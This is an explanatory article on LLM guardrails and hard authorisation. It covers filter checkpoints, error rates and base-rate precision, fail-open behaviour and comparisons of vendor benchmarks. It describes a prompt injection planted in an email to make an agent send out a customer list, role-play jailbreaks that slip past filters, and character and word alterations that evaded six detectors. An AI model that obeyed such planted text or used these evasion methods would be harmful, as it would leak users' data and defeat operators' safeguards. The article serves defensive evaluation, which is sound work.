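# Evasion of LLM content guardrails, denial of service through them, and hard authorisation

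## Filtering content and checking permission

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Certain wording can make them break rules that their developers set, so companies add guardrails to catch that wording, or at least its results. A guardrail is a software component that checks a model's input, output or proposed action and allows or blocks it. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, which may happen without the user doing anything wrong, an outsider places instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model reads them and acts on them against its user or operator.

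Guardrails let some attacks through and block some people who have done nothing wrong. Wrongful blocks are a nuisance even when accidental, and an attacker who provokes enough of them can make a system unavailable to its legitimate users, which security engineers call denial of service. Security engineers also have a much older tool than the guardrail, hard authorisation, in which ordinary code outside the model checks whether a given identity may perform a given action on a given resource. A bank's computers run such a check whenever a teller tries to open a customer's account.

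### One request and the checks around it

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, databases or code. Suppose a clerk in an accounts department has one that can read her mailbox and send email for her. She asks it to find this month's invoice from a supplier and forward it to the colleague who approves payments. But an outsider has inserted a line into the supplier's email telling any assistant that reads it to send the company's customer list to an outside address.

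Her request first goes through an input filter, a guardrail that checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The filter should let the request pass, because there is nothing wrong with it and the hostile text is still in the mailbox.

A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model, which its developers have trained to refuse certain requests. This refusal training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an operator cannot adjust it as he would a filter. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts a jailbreak as successful only when it gets past both the guardrail and the refusal training, so it separates the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that end in a harmful answer. If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and the model refuses 80% of those, 2% succeed. A test of the model alone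 may well overstate that refusal rate, because the attacks that reach the model have already passed a filter, and the wording that got them through may also get them past the refusal training.

The model now proposes searching the mailbox. An action reviewer, which is a guardrail for proposed actions, may examine the proposal, and then the mail server checks whether the clerk's account has permission to open the mailbox. It does, so the server returns the email containing the planted line. A filter on tool results could catch the line at this point. If it doesn't, the model may propose sending the customer list outside the company, and the action reviewer may or may not flag that as inconsistent with the clerk's request. The mail server then checks permission again. If the company allows the assistant to send mail only to internal addresses, the server blocks the message, however persuasive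 the planted line was. Finally, an output filter checks the assistant's reply before the clerk sees it.

Commercial products follow roughly this layout. Microsoft offers four checkpoints on Foundry, its platform for building with models: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The middle two exist only for agents, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, describes guards at much the same places. A guard can allow, block, redact or retry, and a guard on a tool call can also defer the call until somebody approves it. Some guardrails, of a kind neither product lists, look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal states while it runs. Wang and colleagues point out that this generally requires access to the model's internals, which customers of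 a closed commercial model do not have.

A checkpoint works only if someone has switched it on. On Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully replaces the one on the agent's model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a filter for violent content, but the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output. Foundry therefore doesn't scan that agent's tool calls or their results for violence, whatever the model's settings.

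### From text to a score to a block

The simplest guardrails match text against fixed patterns, such as keywords or the shape of a phone number. They are fast and anyone can inspect them, but a new phrasing defeats them. Most commercial filters are classifier guardrails. A developer collects texts, labels them harmful or harmless, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network then gives each new text a score, say between 0 and 1, and a line of code blocks the text if its score is at or above a threshold.

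Some products sort the score into bands. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's answer through several classifiers. The classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm each rate the text as safe, low, medium or high. The customer picks the level at which blocking starts. "Low" is the strictest setting and "high" the most lenient, unless Microsoft approves turning the filter off altogether. Separate yes-or-no classifiers look for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents. When a prompt trips the filter, the calling program gets an error instead of an answer. When the model's answer trips it, the answer comes back empty or cut short, with a note that it was filtered. If the application shows text as the model produces it, the user may have read the first part of the answer before the filter blocks the rest.

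A reasoning guardrail is a language model that writes an analysis before its verdict. Wang and colleagues say that guardrails built on language models understand language better and give explanations that a person can read, but need considerably more computing. The verdict is usually in words, so there may be no numerical threshold to adjust, and the operator has to change the guardrail's instructions instead.

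With a score, the operator's main decision is where to put the threshold. Attacks tend to score high and harmless texts low, but the two groups overlap. A security researcher quoting an attack in order to ask about it can easily score higher than an attack in polite disguise. No threshold separates them all, and each possible threshold gives a different pair of error rates:

- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful or attacking inputs that the guardrail lets through. Statisticians call it the false negative rate.
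- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks, or the false positive rate.

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it block more of everything, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it has the opposite effect. A filter's maker can therefore advertise almost any miss rate if nobody asks for the false alarm rate at the same setting. For example, a filter that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero. Only a better classifier, whose scores for harmful and harmless content overlap less, can lower one rate without raising the other. When testers alter attacks to escape detection, the share that gets through is called the evasion rate, and it can be far higher than the miss rate on the unaltered attacks.

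### Why most blocks can be wrong

An operator cannot tell from either rate how likely a block is to be right. The share of blocks that are right is the filter's **precision**, which depends on how common attacks are.

If a filter with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, it stops 900 attacks and lets 100 through. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. About 92% of the 10,890 blocked requests are therefore harmless.

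In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With attacks this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the filter stopped all 1,000 attacks, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with misses unchanged, would raise it from 8.3% to 47%. The table shows the same million requests at three thresholds, with invented error rates of the kind that moving a threshold produces.

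| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 3% | 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row stops 70 more attacks but blocks almost 40,000 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack does, which this calculation doesn't include.

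Axelsson analysed the same problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He begins with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick people and 1% of them test positive too. People asked to estimate this chance usually guess much too high, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

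He then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million relate to an intrusion. Even a detector that never misses would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false alarm rate and a detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms are still real, so missed detections have little effect on this share. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. The installation is hypothetical and other assumptions would shift the numbers, but the share of real alarms would still depend mainly on the false alarm rate unless the ratio of attacks to ordinary activity were very different.

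Axelsson expected that if half or more of the alarms were false, the person answering them would stop believing any of them. He admitted that his evidence was indirect. Nobody had run the experiment for computer intrusions, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and mills. A guardrail that blocks automatically shifts the burden of false alarms to users, because each one blocks a legitimate request before anyone can dismiss it. Users complain, and the operator is tempted to raise the threshold for blocking. Microsoft advises customers who find legitimate content blocked to try different severity levels, among other things.

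The base rate also affects how to read a filter's test results. The miss rate is measured only on attacks and the false alarm rate only on harmless prompts, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Precision does depend on it, so the filter in the example, which has a precision of 8% on the million requests, would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the prompts are attacks.

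### Many attempts

A miss rate describes one attempt, and attackers seldom stop at one. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt gets through. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 5% and *k* = 50, this probability is about 92%. It passes 50% after 14 attempts. If *p* is lowered to 1%, the probability is still about 39% after 50 attempts and reaches 92% after 250.

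The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent, which can make it overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sends the identical text fifty times to a classifier with a fixed threshold gets the same score every time. If the first attempt fails, so do the rest, and the formula greatly overstates his chance. Understating it is the more serious error. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who refine their prompts between attempts, sometimes using a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies. These attackers learn from each failure, so *p* rises as the attempts go on. An operator can limit *k* by suspending accounts after a few blocks. The 92% illustrates how quickly a small miss rate adds up, but does not predict any real attacker's success.

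The same formula applies to false alarms, except that the repeated attempts come from an honest user. A guardrail may check an agent at every step of a long task. With a 1% false alarm rate and 50 checks, about 39% of harmless tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once, again assuming independence. In practice the blocks would cluster, and people whose daily work involves alarming vocabulary, such as nurses or security analysts, would be blocked far more often than other users.

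### Whether this party may do this

Hard authorisation checks whether a party is allowed to take an action, whereas a filter checks whether text looks bad.

The vocabulary comes largely from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that a system grants authorisations to and can hold accountable, though many systems now use the term "subject". A permission is one particular form of access, so permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it. The most familiar way to store permissions is an access control list, which names the principals that may use a given object.

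A permission check therefore takes a subject, an action and a resource, and looks for a rule that allows the combination. In the clerk's case, the subject is the assistant acting on her behalf, the action is "send mail" and the resource is the recipient's address. The rules allow only colleagues' addresses. The planted line in the supplier's email can change what the model proposes, but the check does not take the email as an input, so rewording the line cannot get any other address approved. The check also has no miss rate of the kind calculated in the last few pages, because the same subject, action and resource under the same rules always give the same result. It can still give the wrong result if the rule, the code or the identity attached to the request is wrong.

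Bhattarai and Vu (2026) centre their position paper, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, on this contrast. They argue that a model cannot learn from a text whether the request in it has permission, because "authorization is a property of the deployment context, not of the text itself". The instruction "Send the customer list to this address" may be a crime or a routine order, depending on who gives it and what they have permission to do. Bhattarai and Vu divide the work into three steps. The model proposes an action, in a fixed format and from a finite list of action types. A checker that contains no language model takes the action, its details and the context (identity, session, labels on the data) and returns "allow" or "deny". Trusted code then carries out the action if the checker allows it. They grant that learned filters can lower the rate of successful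 attacks, but hold that such filters remain probabilistic.

They state that their guarantee holds if the checker is correctly written and no action can bypass it. The guarantee also covers only forbidden actions. If a user with permission to send email sends something harmful, the checker will allow it. If the line in the supplier's email had been an instruction to forward a false invoice to the colleague who approves payments, forwarding it would have passed every permission check in the example. A content filter might or might not have caught it.

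Saltzer and Schroeder's paper sets out two design principles that determine how much protection a permission check gives. One is **least privilege**, which means that each program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. An assistant that files invoices needs to read one mailbox and write to a handful of addresses. If the company runs it under an administrator's account for convenience, the checks still run, but every request passes. Least privilege limits what an attacker can do after taking control of the model, but doesn't prevent the takeover.

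**Complete mediation** means that every access to every object is checked. A check on the assistant's "send mail" tool is of little use if the assistant can also run code that connects to the mail server directly. The check must also be repeated for each access, because permissions can change. Programs often save time by remembering that a check succeeded and skipping the next one, but if the clerk moves to another department at noon, a result remembered from eleven o'clock is wrong.

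Both principles have carried over into advice for people who build with language models. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes excessive agency in its list of common risks. Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, tells developers to put authorisation in the systems that the model calls rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. Those systems should check every request against the security policy. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives Android developers the same instruction, and describes excessive agency as overly broad permissions that let an attacker trick a model into harmful actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's next ranking.

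### When the check gives no answer

Any check can crash, time out or lose its network connection, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the system will then let the request through (the check *fails open*) or block it (the check *fails closed*).

According to Microsoft's documentation, its content filter fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message indicating this. Developers can write code that checks for the message and discards the unfiltered answer. Without that check, the assistant will be unfiltered for as long as the outage lasts, and the developer may not notice because everything appears to work.

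Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on what it does. A shop's chatbot that stops answering whenever its filter is slow loses customers over a small risk, while a payment system that pays out whenever its check is slow has no effective check. An attacker who can overload or stall a filter can exploit either choice. If the filter fails open, the attacker's next request gets through unexamined, and if it fails closed, everyone else is shut out.

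Permission systems traditionally refuse by default, during normal operation as well as outages. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper recommends denying access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The 1975 paper favours this default partly because it makes mistakes easier to discover. If someone forgets a rule that grants access, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the owner can quickly fix it. In a system that allows access by default, a forgotten rule that should forbid access can go unnoticed because nobody who gets in has a reason to complain.

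Content guardrails generally pass whatever the classifier does not flag. Setting a filter to fail closed changes only what happens when the filter gives no verdict. When the filter is working normally, an attack that scores just under the threshold still gets through, and the operator cannot tell from the response that it did.

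## Three cloud platforms' filters on the same prompts

A missed attack looks like any other request, so misses can only be counted by sending a filter prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* reports such a count for the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it identifies only as Platform 1, 2 and 3. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own protection for AI systems and advertises it in the article, so it gains if the platforms' filters look inadequate. Withholding the names removes the temptation to make a particular rival look bad, but it also stops anyone from checking the results.

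### 1,123 prompts at the strictest settings

Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025. Its 1,000 harmless prompts came mainly from four collections: general knowledge questions, maths problems, Python code to review and descriptions of pictures. Some used alarming words innocently, as in a question about what "kill switch" means in software. The 123 attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak prompts. Unit 42 chose them from 300 because human reviewers had judged that they had worked before.

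All three platforms ran the same language model, with every safety filter on and every threshold at its strictest. A customer on gentler settings should expect more misses and fewer false alarms than these input filters produced:

| Platform | Attacks missed (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Missed attacks that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 (41%) | 1 (0.1%) | 5 |
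| 2 | 11 (9%) | 6 (0.6%) | 0 |
| 3 | 9 (7%) | 131 (13.1%) | 0 |

Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's filter blocked 65 of the 123 attacks and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Its miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 47%, but the ranking of the three platforms is the same either way.

Platform 3's filter caught two more of the 123 attacks than Platform 2's, which could easily be chance. It also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, a difference too large to be chance. If one request in a thousand were an attack, about 13% of the requests Platform 2 blocked would be attacks, compared with less than 1% for Platform 3. Unit 42 tested each filter only at its strictest setting, which evidently differs a lot between platforms. Platform 3 might do as well as Platform 2 if it were set one level lower.

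Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, 25 were requests to review code, six were factual questions and five concerned images. All seven false alarms from the other two input filters were code reviews. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats in code as exploits. One of the blocked scripts turned a model's data into charts.

The 13.1% is therefore an average over the mix of prompts that Unit 42 chose. If the four collections supplied 250 prompts each (Unit 42 gives no breakdown), Platform 3 blocked 38% of the maths questions and about 2% of the factual ones. At those rates, a school could not use it for a maths tutor, though it might be adequate for a museum's chatbot.

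Most of the missed attacks hid the request in role play: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. Unit 42 concludes that this disguise works well against filters. It may be right, but it doesn't report how many of the 123 attacks used role play. If nearly all of them did, we would expect these figures even if role play were no better than other disguises at evading filters.

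### What the model refused anyway

Unit 42 then turned the input filters off and sent all 123 attacks straight to the model. The model refused 109 of them, or 89%, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to stop. Platform 1's output filter stopped nine and missed five, Platform 2's stopped 13 and missed one, and Platform 3's stopped eight and missed six. The article also gives lower counts of two, one and none for the answers these filters stopped. The lower counts seem to cover only attacks that had already passed an input filter, but Unit 42 does not explain the difference.

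This test shows no sign that the model refused less often once an attack had got past a filter. Of the 51 attacks that Platform 1's input filter missed, 46 (90%) got no harmful answer, which almost exactly matches the model's refusal rate on the whole set. The comparison is rough because only five attacks got a harmful answer, and nobody had adapted the fixed prompts to either defence.

The model would have refused at least 100 of the 114 attacks that Platform 3's input filter blocked, because it would have given only 14 harmful answers without any filter. The input filters still mattered, because no harmful answer got through on Platforms 2 or 3 with them on. The same filter would prevent more harmful answers from a model that refuses less often. It is unclear how typical the 89% refusal rate is, because Unit 42 does not name the model, and developers can train their models on public jailbreaks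 like these.

### The same products in other tests

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh named the products they tested. They found 13 security tools, nine proprietary and four open-source, but could test only seven because several proprietary vendors did not take part. Vendors that expected poor results had reason to decline, so the seven tested tools may be better than the market as a whole.

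Palit and Woods wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts, 121 of them harmless, for four imaginary applications such as a translator and a banking assistant. They ran each prompt alone and then with the application's standing instructions in front of it, and also tested the tools on Deepset, an existing public set. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 50% of attacks in the bare prompts and wrongly blocked 5.7% of harmless ones. With the standing instructions added, its false-alarm rate rose to 14%, and the accuracy they report implies that it caught about 71% of attacks. On Deepset it also caught 71%, but with a false-alarm rate of only 0.7%, a twentieth of that rate.

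Palit and Woods also asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, an early chatbot model, to classify the prompts. With the standing instructions, it caught 99% of attacks but also blocked 86% of harmless prompts. Overall, 78% of its verdicts were correct. Blocking every prompt would have scored 76%, because about three quarters of the prompts in the benchmark were attacks.

Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* comes from a consultancy, which ran the products in their default configurations. It scored them by F1, a single number that combines precision with recall, the share of attacks caught:

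F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wavestone tested the filters of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all three scored above 80%. Microsoft's filter never blocked a harmless prompt, and Amazon's caught the most attacks. In a second test, with an automated attack tool, all three blocked between 95% and 97% of attacks. Wavestone placed a language model behind the filters and does not say whether it counted the model's refusals as blocks. On the two products with adjustable sensitivity, a higher setting caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

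LLM Guard, an open-source tool, let every prompt through in Wavestone's test, although Palit and Woods rated it one of the two best tools overall. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested it on a deliberately hard set, where harmless prompts contain attack-like language. LLM Guard caught no attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, and 0.3% of attacks at a threshold that allowed 5%.

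F1 makes such results hard to compare because precision depends on the proportion of attacks. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that proportion, *a*, so its F1 is 2*a*/(1 + *a*). On Wavestone's set, where one third of the prompts are attacks, its F1 is 50%. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint on how to test detectors, pooled 16 public benchmarks in which about 73% of the prompts were attacks, so the same filter would score about 84% there.

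Microsoft's filter did far worse on a test with different subject matter. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from official policies in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They had language models write texts that break each rule and harmless texts on the same topic, then tested 19 guardrails on both. Two of the researchers have posts at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

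The main results table gives F1 and recall, but not false alarm rates. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful items in finance, 0.3% in law and between 11% and 13% in the three parts of the social media domain. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 27% of the harmful items drawn from the EU AI Act, its lowest rate, and 80% of those on cybersecurity, its highest. A second table gives the share of deliberately altered attacks that got past five guardrails, none of them Microsoft's or Amazon's.

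Azure probably got zero in finance because a question about insider trading fits none of the four categories of harm that Microsoft's classifiers score. The filter would therefore be the wrong product for a bank that wants to catch such questions, however well it detects threats and abuse.

### Bedrock at 6%, 74% and 87%

Three companies that sell guardrails have published tables comparing their own product with Amazon's and Microsoft's. GuardionAI published the undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard*, and NeuralTrust ran its comparison in July 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present their firm's product, DKnownAI Guard, in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*. Each entry below gives the share of attacks caught, then the false alarm rate.

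| Source | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Seller's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | 5.7% / 0.3% | 27.9% / 2.4% | 84.6% / 16.3% |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreaks | 74.1% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 92.0% / 2.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 87.2% / 10.2% | 83.9% / 14.5% | 96.5% / 9.6% |

Each seller's product catches the most attacks in its own table. This can happen without falsified numbers, because a company builds its detector around the attacks it considers important, then tests it with attacks of the same kind. NeuralTrust acknowledges that it built its test set around its own categories and calls this a home-field advantage.

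Bedrock's rates differ by more than 80 points between the first row and the last, and the test sets account for part of that. GuardionAI included conversations that turn hostile over several messages and attacks that a program keeps rewriting in response to the model's answers. Within NeuralTrust's test alone, Bedrock caught 98% of attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions, 51% of indirect attacks and 40% of fragmentary, template-like ones. A tester could give Bedrock almost any score between 40% and 98% by changing the proportions of these attacks.

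The harmless prompts differed too. Li and colleagues took all their material from collections of harmful prompts and had human reviewers relabel it. The 166 prompts that the reviewers considered harmless were borderline cases, which explains why even the best product blocked nearly 10% of them. DKnownAI Guard had 16 false alarms and Bedrock had 17, so one different label from the reviewers could have produced a tie.

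Configuration probably matters as much. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, at medium to medium-high sensitivity. Li and colleagues counted a block if any filter fired, including those for hate, violence and sexual content, and much of their test set consisted of requests for such material. For Azure, they counted any severity above zero as a block.

In NeuralTrust's test, Bedrock caught 74% of jailbreaks when low-confidence detections counted as blocks, but 45% when only high-confidence ones did. Azure's filter for toxic text varied even more with its setting, catching 84% at the strictest level, 27% at the middle one and 4% at the most lenient. Whether either product looks effective can therefore depend on a setting that the headline figure doesn't show.

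The products also change. According to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), Amazon introduced a new interface to Bedrock Guardrails in June that returns scores between 0 and 1 and lets customers set thresholds. NeuralTrust's comparison, run the following month, still used Bedrock's confidence levels. NeuralTrust varied the settings on a fixed set of prompts, but the three sellers tested on different prompts, so readers cannot tell from their tables how much of the difference in results comes from the attacks, the settings or the product version.

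### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

Goehausen and Sousa identify two common faults in published tests: sellers choose a different threshold for each test set, or they don't disclose the threshold. Customers can't reproduce scores from thresholds chosen separately for each test set, because they have to pick one threshold before the traffic arrives. Goehausen and Sousa used a single threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks, set so that their detector, Gate, wrongly blocked at most 1% of the pooled harmless prompts. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks. At the threshold with the highest F1, it caught 98.9%, but its false alarm rate rose to 4.2%.

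Gate is compared with a rival by moving Gate's threshold until its false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it blocks, matches the rival's published rate on the same test set. The two are then compared on F1 or another detection score. On ilion-bench, a benchmark of role-playing prompts, Gate scored an F1 of 74.6% at its single threshold, while Lakera Guard scored 80.9% with a false alarm rate of 29.5%. When Gate's threshold was lowered to give the same false alarm rate, its F1 rose to 83.9%.

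This method requires the rival's false alarm rate, which Goehausen and Sousa found competitors publish less often than any other measure. For three test sets they had no such rate for Lakera and assumed 1% for Gate's side of the comparison. They also chose the matching threshold on the same prompts that they then scored, which they admit slightly favours Gate. The method makes the comparison fairer, but they are still developers ranking their own product, which they place first on eight of the benchmarks.

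NeuralTrust says it leads Bedrock by 18 points "at matched false-positive rates", but the rates in its own table don't match. On 10,800 harmless prompts, NeuralTrust's detector raised about 250 false alarms and Bedrock at most five. A matched comparison would raise NeuralTrust's threshold until its false alarms were as rare as Bedrock's, then count the attacks it still caught. The strictest threshold it reports, 0.95, still gives 2.1% false alarms, so most of the harmless prompts it blocks score above 0.95. At a higher threshold, it might keep much of its lead or lose all of it. The gap in false alarms is even wider in GuardionAI's table, with a rate more than 50 times Bedrock's.

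Matching two products' false alarm rates works only for the harmless prompts in the test. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined a detector that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly overall. But to catch at least half the attacks, it had to flag at least 15.5% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks, even when the testers used the correct labels to choose the threshold. Two products with equal false alarm rates on ordinary questions may therefore flag a security analyst's harmless prompts at very different rates.

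### What a buyer can infer from one rate

A buyer who reads only that a filter catches 92% of attacks learns very little about how it will perform. The seller may have reached that figure by blocking a sixth of all harmless prompts, or by testing on attacks that resemble the training data. The buyer also needs to know the false alarm rate at the same threshold, the kinds of attacks and harmless prompts used in the test, which filters were on, and the test date.

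Platform 1's input filter missed more than 40% of a set of public, unaltered jailbreaks at its strictest setting. Customers had no stricter setting to choose, and nobody had tailored the attacks to the filter, so it was a weak defence against jailbreaks of this type in March 2025. Poly-Guard's result of zero for Azure in finance supports a similarly narrow conclusion about texts of that kind, at least in the configuration tested. Neither result is strong evidence of how the same product performs now, or how it handles other types of attack.

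Even a carefully reported false alarm rate is uncertain when the sample is small. If a filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless prompts, the chance that it blocks none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *f* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the highest false alarm rate still reasonably possible after a test with no false alarms. If a filter had blocked none of the 166 harmless items that Li and colleagues used, its true rate on such items could still have been 1.8%.

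The 2026 comparisons of Amazon's and Microsoft's filters cited above all come from competitors, so independent tests would help. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that in March the testing company NSS Labs published a framework for such tests, with support from Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and the security company F5. Amazon and Microsoft sell filters that the tests would cover.

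Meanwhile, a buyer can test a filter on its own traffic. It would collect real, harmless requests from its users, set the threshold by the share of them it is willing to block, and then measure how many attacks the filter catches. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests injection detectors for agents at a 1% false alarm rate, points out that a deployment has to fix its threshold in advance, so the buyer should choose the threshold on one batch of harmless requests and check it on another. To be fairly confident that the filter blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, the buyer would need a second batch of about 3,000 requests with no false alarms.

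## Six attack detectors under deliberate evasion

An attacker whose prompt is blocked will probably change it and try again, which tests with fixed prompts don't measure. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered known attacks to escape detection and counted how many got past six detectors.

All six detectors are classifier guardrails. Azure Prompt Shield is Microsoft's hosted commercial service for detecting jailbreaks and injected instructions. Anyone can download the other five: Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, a detector from Vijil, and two versions of a detector from the security company Protect AI. Those whose size the researchers give are far smaller than a chatbot's model.

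### 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks

The prompt injections came from a public dataset whose test portion contains 650 attacks. The researchers removed the jailbreaks, which left 476 prompt injections. They took 78 jailbreaks from a public code repository. They then altered the attacks using 20 methods, 12 that change characters and 8 that change words.

For the five downloadable detectors, the researchers assumed an attacker who can run the detector himself and see its confidence score. He can then tell whether a change has brought a prompt closer to the threshold, even when the verdict stays the same. Azure returns only a verdict. In both cases they assumed unlimited attempts, although an operator could limit them.

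The table shows the share of prompts that each detector missed, first with the prompts unaltered and then averaged over the methods of each kind. The last column gives the highest miss rate for any single method. Protect AI did not train its second version to detect jailbreaks, and NeMo Guard detects only jailbreaks, so each has one row.

| Detector | Attacks | Unaltered | Characters changed (average) | Words changed (average) | Highest |
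|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Jailbreaks | 10% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Injections | 41% | 72% | 63% | 100% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Jailbreaks | 0% | 73% | 13% | 100% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Injections | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 100% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | Jailbreaks | 1% | 51% | 24% | 100% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | Injections | 62% | 77% | 95% | 100% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | Injections | 16% | 20% | 68% | 100% |
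| Vijil | Jailbreaks | 0% | 92% | 36% | 100% |
| Vijil | Injections | 1% | 88% | 15% | 100% |
| NeMo Guard | Jailbreaks | 13% | 73% | 65% | 100% |

The last column has the same value in every row because one of the character changes got every prompt past every detector. Attackers can choose their method, so the averages understate how often a well-informed attacker could evade the detectors.

The evasion rates also include prompts that a detector would have missed anyway. Changing words in the 78 jailbreaks raised Azure's misses only from eight to about ten. On Protect AI's second version, the one method that always evaded detection raises the average for character changes. The other eleven methods averaged 13% evasion, slightly below the detector's miss rate on unaltered prompts, so some of those changes may have made the attacks easier to detect.

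The comparison is rougher for injections. The researchers seem to have measured the percentages for unaltered injections before removing the jailbreaks, because they correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650 but not out of the 476 that remained. Azure missed 267 of the 650. Even if all 267 were among the 476, its miss rate on the 476 would have been 56%, still below both of its rates for altered injections. Protect AI's first version could have missed as many as 84% of the 476 before any alteration, in which case changing characters gained the attacker nothing on average.

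Hackett and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so their results include no false alarm rates. Meta's Prompt Guard caught all but one of the unaltered injections, but it may also block many harmless prompts.

An attacker can use an open detector to help evade a closed one. In the paper's tests, using Protect AI's second version to choose which words to change in prompts sent to Azure raised Azure's average evasion rate by about six percentage points for injections, but by less than two for jailbreaks. Hiding a detector's confidence scores therefore gives a vendor only partial protection against evasion.

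### Whether the altered prompts still worked

An attack must get past the detector and still work on the model behind it. Text garbled enough for a small classifier to misclassify may also be unintelligible to the model, but the table still counts it as a success. Hackett and colleagues argue that large models can often interpret altered text that detectors cannot, because developers train the two on different data. This is plausible, but it needs checking for each method.

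They placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and report running their own tests of whether the altered prompts still worked. They give no figures, and acknowledge that the question needs more rigorous measurement. This matters in one of their printed examples, where the alteration replaces the word that marked some medical information as confidential. A hospital clerk might properly make the request that remains, so a detector that lets it through has arguably made no mistake.

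The 100% therefore measures how often prompts evaded detectors. The rate of successful attacks is probably lower, because some altered prompts will have stopped working and the model would refuse some of the rest.

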